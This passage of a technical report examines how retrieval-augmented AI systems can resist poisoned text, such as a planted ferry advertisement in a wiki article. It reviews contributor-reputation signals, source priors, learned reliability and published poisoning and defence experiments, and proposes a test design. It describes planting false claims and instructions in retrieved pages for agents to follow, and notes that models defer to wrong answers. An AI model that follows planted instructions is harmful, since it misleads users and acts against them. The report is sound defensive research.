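Software can correct some of these errors. West and Lee suggest comparing all the files in a change to detect moved code, which Git can now do to some extent. Errors caused by deleting good but obsolete code are harder to correct, because the code's author did nothing wrong and the deletion looks the same as a repair. The original WikiTrust rules might work better for documentation on GitHub than they did for code, since manuals are ordinary prose, but West and Lee left documentation out of their test.

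### Crowdsensus and map edits

OpenStreetMap stores each road, building or shop as an object with numbered versions, and each version includes the username of the person who saved it. A developer could therefore measure how long a contributor's changes last, although comparing two positions of a road requires a different distance measure than comparing two wordings of a sentence.

Google took another approach to business listings on Google Maps. Adler and colleagues' 2010 paper describes Crowdsensus, which estimates both the correct details of each business and the reliability of each person who supplied them. Crowdsensus relies on the fact that a field such as a phone number, unlike an encyclopaedia article, usually has one right answer, even if nobody at Google knows it.

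The software works in rounds:

1. Give every user the same starting estimate of reliability.
2. For each field, combine the users' answers with their reliability to estimate how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Raise the reliability of users whose answers are probably right, and lower it for the others.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new estimates.

Suppose a business has ten possible phone numbers. Two users give one number and a third user gives another. A user with 50% reliability knows the answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. If all three have 50% reliability, the number given by two users has an 86% chance of being right. But if other listings suggest that those two users have 30% reliability and the third has 95%, the third user's number has an 84% chance of being right.

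Adler and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated fields and 100 simulated users. With ten answers per field, it chose the wrong value 2.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a calculation of the same kind that ignored user reliability. With five answers per field, the error rates were 12.6% and 22%.

The simulated users made their mistakes independently, but real users often don't. For example, a hundred people may have copied an outdated number from the same coupon. Google's version used extra methods to allow for this and to resist spam, but the simulation didn't test them. Accounts that deliberately agree with one another pose a similar problem. According to the paper, established users would probably find a second Google account too much trouble, but that is less reassuring today because verified accounts are cheap.

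Crowdsensus also kept its scores secret, which let its designers use methods that would have been hard to explain to contributors. Outside retrieval systems therefore can't get its reliability estimates. Another Google service, Map Maker, let people draw roads and parks. It automatically accepted edits from users with enough reputation and sent the rest to high-reputation users for review, much as Flagged Revisions does. Google closed it in 2017.

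### Ranking web pages by author

Google's "Agent rank" patent, filed in 2005 and granted in 2009, describes a way to score authors across the whole web. People would digitally sign the text they wrote or reviewed, and software would calculate a score for each signer and use it to rank search results. Because a signature could cover part of a page, the system could have worked for pages with many writers, but only if those writers signed their work.

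Google (2011) introduced a simpler system called authorship markup. Website owners added a tag to an article's code to link the article to a page about its author, so search engines could recognise work by the same person on different sites. For a time, search results showed the author's name and photograph.

Google removed the photographs in June 2014 and ended the scheme that August. WP Tavern's *Google Authorship is Officially Dead, WordPress Authorship Plugins are Now Obsolete* reports that Google spokesman John Mueller said the information was less useful to searchers than the company had hoped and could distract them from the results. According to The Next Web (2014), Mueller added that in Google's tests, removing it generally hadn't reduced visits to websites or increased clicks on advertisements.

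These reasons concern what people saw on the results page, not whether an author's earlier work predicts the quality of a new article. Still, Google could have hidden the names and kept using the data for ranking. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Mueller confirmed Google had stopped processing the data altogether, which suggests the company didn't find it very valuable. Traphagen, in *It's Over*, called the scheme a three-year experiment.

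The markup would have been of little use on user-editable sites anyway, because it identified the author of an article rather than of each sentence and didn't record what other people had done with that author's work.

### Where a developer can find which signals

Contributor records and text histories are also available for OpenStreetMap, public GitHub projects and, subject to the licence questions, Stack Exchange. Many smaller wikis run on MediaWiki and publish the same kind of history, though often with too few edits to score any contributor. Accounts on a company's internal wiki usually belong to identifiable employees, so sockpuppets are much less of a worry there.

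On Reddit, and on most forums and social networks, an outsider can get at most account data and votes. This limit matters because research agents often retrieved Reddit pages in Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's poisoning experiment.

Google Maps listings, online shops, company websites and most news articles don't provide an edit history or a usable record of who contributed the text. A news article may name its author, but it seldom shows how editors have changed the text. A developer who stores copies of these pages can tell roughly when a sentence appeared, but not who added it.

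## How do these signals enter a retrieval system, and what has been measured?

Developers can already get Wikipedia articles with most of these signals attached. A retrieval system can use the signals to exclude text, rank it lower, replace it with an older revision or label it for the model. Researchers have tested trust values for whole sources and for types of source, with mixed results. But no published study seems to have tested weights for individual contributors or revisions against planted text.

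### The data Wikimedia supplies

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service for companies that reuse its content in bulk. It attaches what it calls credibility signals to the article revisions it delivers. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists signals of three kinds:

| Subject | Main signals |
|---|---|
| Article | Protection level, number of editors watching the page, whether editors have hidden the text, the comment or the editor's name |
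| Revision | Revert risk, two scores for references, size, edit comment, maintenance tags, flags for breaking news and stable versions |
| Editor | Name, edit count, user rights, date of first edit, whether the account is a bot |

Some of these help with problems that account standing and revert risk do not solve. For example, a new article has no earlier revision to use, but the feed shows whether Wikipedia is keeping it out of search engines. Wikipedia does this for articles less than 90 days old that nobody has patrolled, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*. A system could also use a shorter waiting time when an article has the breaking-news flag.

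The reference-risk score is less useful for finding planted text. Wikimedia Enterprise calculates one score for all of a page's references, partly from how well citations to each domain tend to survive. The score therefore can't show whether one new reference supports the sentence beside it.

The signals can also disagree. In a published sample, an editor with 1,632 edits, active since October 2022, tried to simplify one cell of a table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The account was extended confirmed and 527 editors were watching the page, but the edit's revert risk was 0.72. A rule based on edit count would probably accept this revision, while a rule that rejects revert risks above 0.5 would reject it. The sample doesn't include what happened to the edit, so we can't tell which rule would have been right.

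In a second sample, an edit by a bot with 3.6 million edits has a revert risk of only 0.16. The edit's comment describes reformatting one link, yet the page's length falls from 305,917 to 240,501 characters. The sample may combine data from different revisions, but in live data such a mismatch would be a good reason to check what the edit removed.

Wikimedia Enterprise warns that a single revision is weak evidence of trustworthiness, even if the most trusted editor saved it, and that trust can grow only over several revisions. Its help page adds that the signals are not filters or rankings. Developers must choose their own thresholds.

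The editor fields describe whoever saved the latest revision. Suppose Devi corrects a comma in the bridge article one minute after Visitor88 adds the ferry advertisement. The newest revision then comes with Devi's long record and probably a low revert risk, although the article still contains the advertisement. To judge passages, a system has to store the signals for each revision and use a tool such as WikiWho to trace every sentence to the revision that introduced it.

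### Four ways to use a signal

Here is how each use would treat Visitor88's sentence:

| Use | Effect on the ferry sentence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The system discards it | The system would also discard a new account's report of a real closure |
| Down-weight | It appears lower in the results | It still reaches the model if few other passages match the question |
| Fall back | The system reads revision 102 | The system misses any genuine changes made since |
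| Label | The model sees a note that the sentence is new and unconfirmed | The model may ignore the note |

To exclude text, a system needs a cutoff. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use a standard formula from decision theory. If admitting a planted passage does ρ times as much harm as blocking a good one, the system should block a passage when:

probability that it is planted ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

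The cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and about 9% if using planted text is ten times as harmful as the other mistake. The formula requires the probability that text is planted, which a revert-risk score doesn't give. A developer would first have to measure how often edits with each score contain planted text.

Excluding whole sites is simpler, but the system may not replace the pages it loses. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated platforms, Co-STORM didn't search for other pages and used an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. They also estimated that having a model inspect every retrieved search excerpt would add 33–61% to the number of model calls the three agents make. Checking stored account data needs no extra model calls.

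### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the simplest form of down-weighting:

score = similarity to the question × prior for the source type

They chose these priors by judgement:

| Source type | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
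| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

The collection had 120 health documents, including ten with false or misleading medical claims. The researchers labelled those ten as user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten questions, the system found the 15 most similar documents, applied the priors and kept the top five.

With the priors, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted ones fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 of the 50 places to 14. The number of planted documents fell for four questions, did not change for four and rose for two. At least one planted document remained in the top five for every question.

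That is a weak result for a test that favoured the method. A planted document with a prior of 0.40 has to be about 2.4 times as similar to the question as a peer-reviewed one to outrank it. The small collection may not have had enough good documents on each subject to fill the top five. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that, in the two cases that got worse, the priors pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources and left room for planted ones. Planted documents falsely labelled as coming from high-rated sources were harder to keep out.

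They also varied the gap between the highest and lowest priors, using four of the questions:

| Gap between priors | Relevant documents in the top five |
|---|---|
| No priors | 50% |
| 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.65 (the values above) | 80% |
| 0.89 | 80% |

The exact values therefore seem to matter less than a wide enough gap. But the test used only four questions, and it measured relevance, not how much planted text got through.

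### Why one prior for a site can't separate its passages

If two passages have the same prior, multiplying by it can't change their order. Suppose somebody asks how to cross the river near the bridge, and the system finds two passages from the wiki and one from the highway authority, whose prior is 0.9:

| Passage | Similarity | Score with a wiki prior of 0.4 | Score with a wiki prior of 0.9 | Score with separate weights |
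|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry advertisement | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Old passage about the bridge | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Highway authority's page | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the whole wiki has one prior, the advertisement always scores higher than the old passage, and raising or lowering the prior moves both above or below the highway authority's page. Weighting the two texts separately puts the old passage first and the advertisement last.

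For this to work, each passage needs the weight of the revision that introduced it. If the system gave both passages the weight of the page's current revision, they would again share one value. The software also has to store the advertisement and the old text as separate passages, because no weight can rank one above the other if they are in the same block.

Even separate weights affect only the order of passages. If somebody asks how to book the Corran ferry, the advertisement may be the only passage that mentions it, and it will rank first whatever its weight. A system that uses weights also needs to discard passages that score below a set minimum.

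### Falling back to an older revision

Wikimedia Enterprise recommends using its signals to decide when to update a copy of an article, so developers can wait for a revision that meets their own criteria. The feed gives only the number and length of the previous revision, so developers who need its text have to keep it themselves or fetch it from one of Wikimedia's free services.

The rule also can't rely on the newest revert-risk score alone, because a harmless later edit with a low score, such as Devi's comma, would bring the advertisement back in. The system should record what the skipped edit added and hold back that text until it has settled or somebody has removed it.

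### Learning reliability from feedback

A system can also learn which sources to trust from how its answers turn out. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, built one that searches several independently owned collections. After each answer, the software estimates how much each retrieved document contributed. If the answer was correct, it adds that amount to the reliability of the document's source, and if the answer was wrong, it subtracts it. The ranking formula then combines reliability with relevance:

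final score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to reliability. The system stores the reliability scores on a public blockchain so that no single operator can change them unnoticed. Each update costs 1.1 to 2.6 cents.

Lu and colleagues ran the test on six collections of Wikipedia text, after damaging between 0% and 100% of each. In one version, they replaced words in the correct answers with random words. In the other, each collection covered different articles and mixed damaged documents with good ones. The figures for learned reliability come from the scoring method that estimates each document's contribution without needing the correct answer, and they exclude the first 500 questions, when the system was still learning.

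| Model and damage | Correct, no reliability scores | Correct, learned reliability | Correct, undamaged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, words | 30.6% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3B, documents | 28.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Llama 8B, words | 37.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 8B, documents | 34.4% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

Learning worked well when every collection covered the same articles, because the system could switch to the best one. With the 8B model, the undamaged collection's share of the documents used rose from about 40% to over 80%. Learning helped much less when the best collection often lacked the right article. Ranking by reliability alone did worse than combining it with relevance, and reached only about 34% accuracy with the smaller model on damaged words.

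Wiki contributors are more like the collections with different articles, because a trusted football editor can't replace the only person who wrote about a particular bridge. Most accounts would also never contribute to 500 answers. Feedback can be wrong too, since a user who believes the claim about the Corran ferry might mark the answer as correct, which would raise Visitor88's estimated reliability.

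The test didn't include a good source that turned bad. Kumar and Sahaym simulated this with a different formula, starting from a source with the best possible record. Reviewers had to identify 19 planted documents in a row before the record stopped helping the source. When the software assumed that 5% of all documents were planted instead of 34%, three were enough. Kumar and Sahaym point out that this change also punishes honest sources faster. An honest source would lose its good standing if reviewers wrongly judged 1.3% of its documents to be planted, compared with 11.5% under the 34% assumption.

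Another approach is to get a separate answer from each source and give more reliable sources a bigger vote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes this and allows a source to be as small as one social media account. If the system adds up the votes, a source with a reliability of 0.9 outvotes four accounts with 0.2 each, but not five. A system that counts accounts separately would therefore need to limit the combined vote of new accounts.

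### Do models heed credibility labels?

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced "credibility-aware generation", in which each retrieved document comes with a credibility level and the model learns to take that level into account. Later studies tested how models without such training respond to information about a source.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or thing. Most preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. They also preferred social media accounts with more followers. A label with an account's edit count might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test one.

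Repetition reversed these preferences. When the same claim appeared in two tables from different social media users, every model chose it over the government's. The result was the same when both tables came from one user. But when a single table named two users as its sources, the models still preferred the government's claim, so they were responding to the number of copies rather than the number of people who agreed.

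Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Giving one small model extra training and an instruction about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. A retrieval system can also remove duplicate passages before the model reads them, although this is harder when the wording differs. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so newer models that reason first may do better.

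Models also differ in how they respond to a number. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) presented wrong answers to multiple-choice questions together with a statement of how often their source was right:

| Model | Followed the wrong answer, source "20% reliable" | "50% reliable" | "90% reliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed comparatively little. Following a source that is right 90% of the time may be reasonable, but the result shows the danger of a wrong label. If somebody buys an account with an excellent record, a label based on that record could make the planted text more persuasive than no label would.

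Having the model judge credibility for itself may achieve little. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model assessed how trustworthy the retrieved documents were and then rewrote its answers. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### What nobody seems to have tested

None of these experiments used real edit histories to weight each passage by its author or revision and then measured how much planted text still reached the answers. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) proposes trust scores for documents, websites or authors, which a system could use when indexing text, ranking it and writing the answer. But it tested only a simplified version and notes that the full defence would require substantial re-engineering.

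Kumar and Sahaym included a trust score for each source, but they had to invent the sources. In their data, the source's identity alone perfectly separates planted text from genuine text, so they don't count the score's results as evidence of detection. A test of account standing could have the same flaw if it assigned all the planted text to new accounts and all the genuine text to old ones, because a rule based on account age would then look perfect.

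There is good evidence about several parts of the system, such as how well revert-risk scores predict reverts. But *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) stresses that a poisoning attack's success depends on the model as well as the search, so results for individual parts don't show how the whole system will perform.

### Why a low risk doesn't stop an instruction

A trust score can reduce how often planted text reaches the model, but it doesn't change what the model does with text that gets through. If the model follows a planted instruction, it doesn't matter that the passage ranked fifth or had an estimated risk of only 1%.

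A small risk per passage also becomes a larger risk per task. If one in every 1,000 passages contains a planted instruction and an agent reads 50 passages per task, about 4.9% of tasks will include at least one such instruction. A filter that removes nine-tenths of these instructions would reduce that to about 0.5%, but a service that performs 10,000 tasks a day would still encounter them in about 50 tasks. The attacker can also keep trying until an instruction gets past the filter.

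A system should therefore limit what the model can access even when it reads passages by editors with excellent records. Trust scores are more useful for deciding which claims to believe.

### How to test the whole system

A useful test would measure attack success, accuracy and freshness on the same pages, because improving one can make another worse. It could work like this:

1. Copy a wiki's edit histories and replay them offline, without changing the live site. At each moment, the system sees only the revisions, edit counts, user rights and blocks that existed then.
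2. Add planted revisions to the copy, some with false claims and some with harmless test instructions, such as including a particular word in the answer. Assign them to new, experienced and apparently stolen accounts, and make sure that the genuine edits also come from both new and experienced accounts.
3. Give the planted revisions a realistic range of removal times, including some that nobody removes.
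4. Ask questions about the planted claims, about facts that haven't changed and about facts that genuinely changed during the period.
5. Compare the latest revision, a domain prior, account standing, revert risk, passage trust and a waiting period, first separately and then in combination.
6. Repeat the test with planted edits designed by somebody who knows the rules.

The main results would be:

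| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Share of answers that repeat a planted claim, and separately the share of runs in which the model follows a planted instruction |
| Accuracy | Share of questions about unchanged facts that the system answers correctly, counting no answer as a failure |
| Freshness cost | Share of answers that miss a genuine change, measured ten minutes, an hour, a day and a week after the edit |
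| Effect on newcomers | Share of newcomers' good edits that the system holds back |

Experiments should measure separately how often the planted text reaches the model and how often the model then uses it, as Zhang and colleagues did. With only an overall attack success rate, readers can't tell whether a defence improved the search or the model's judgement.

The accuracy measure is meant to catch filters that remove too much. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the published code of one defence, TrustRAG, on the top five search results, it removed 99% of the planted passages but left the model with no documents for 84 of 100 questions.

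Developers should choose their thresholds using data from an earlier period and report the errors at those settings. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, and 12 didn't report how often the defence blocked good text at the setting it used. A detector can do well on measures of ranking and still fail at its threshold. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym's own detector would have scored a planted document as riskier than a genuine one about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its chosen threshold.

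The planted text also has to resemble genuine edits. The code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, copies the user's question into each planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, one filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. Most of the remaining passages still came up in the search.

The test would need far more cases than the ten questions used to test source priors. A study would need about 430 independent planted edits for each policy to distinguish a 5% attack success rate from a 10% one, using the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing policies on the same edits could reduce that number, but separate results for each type of account would raise it.
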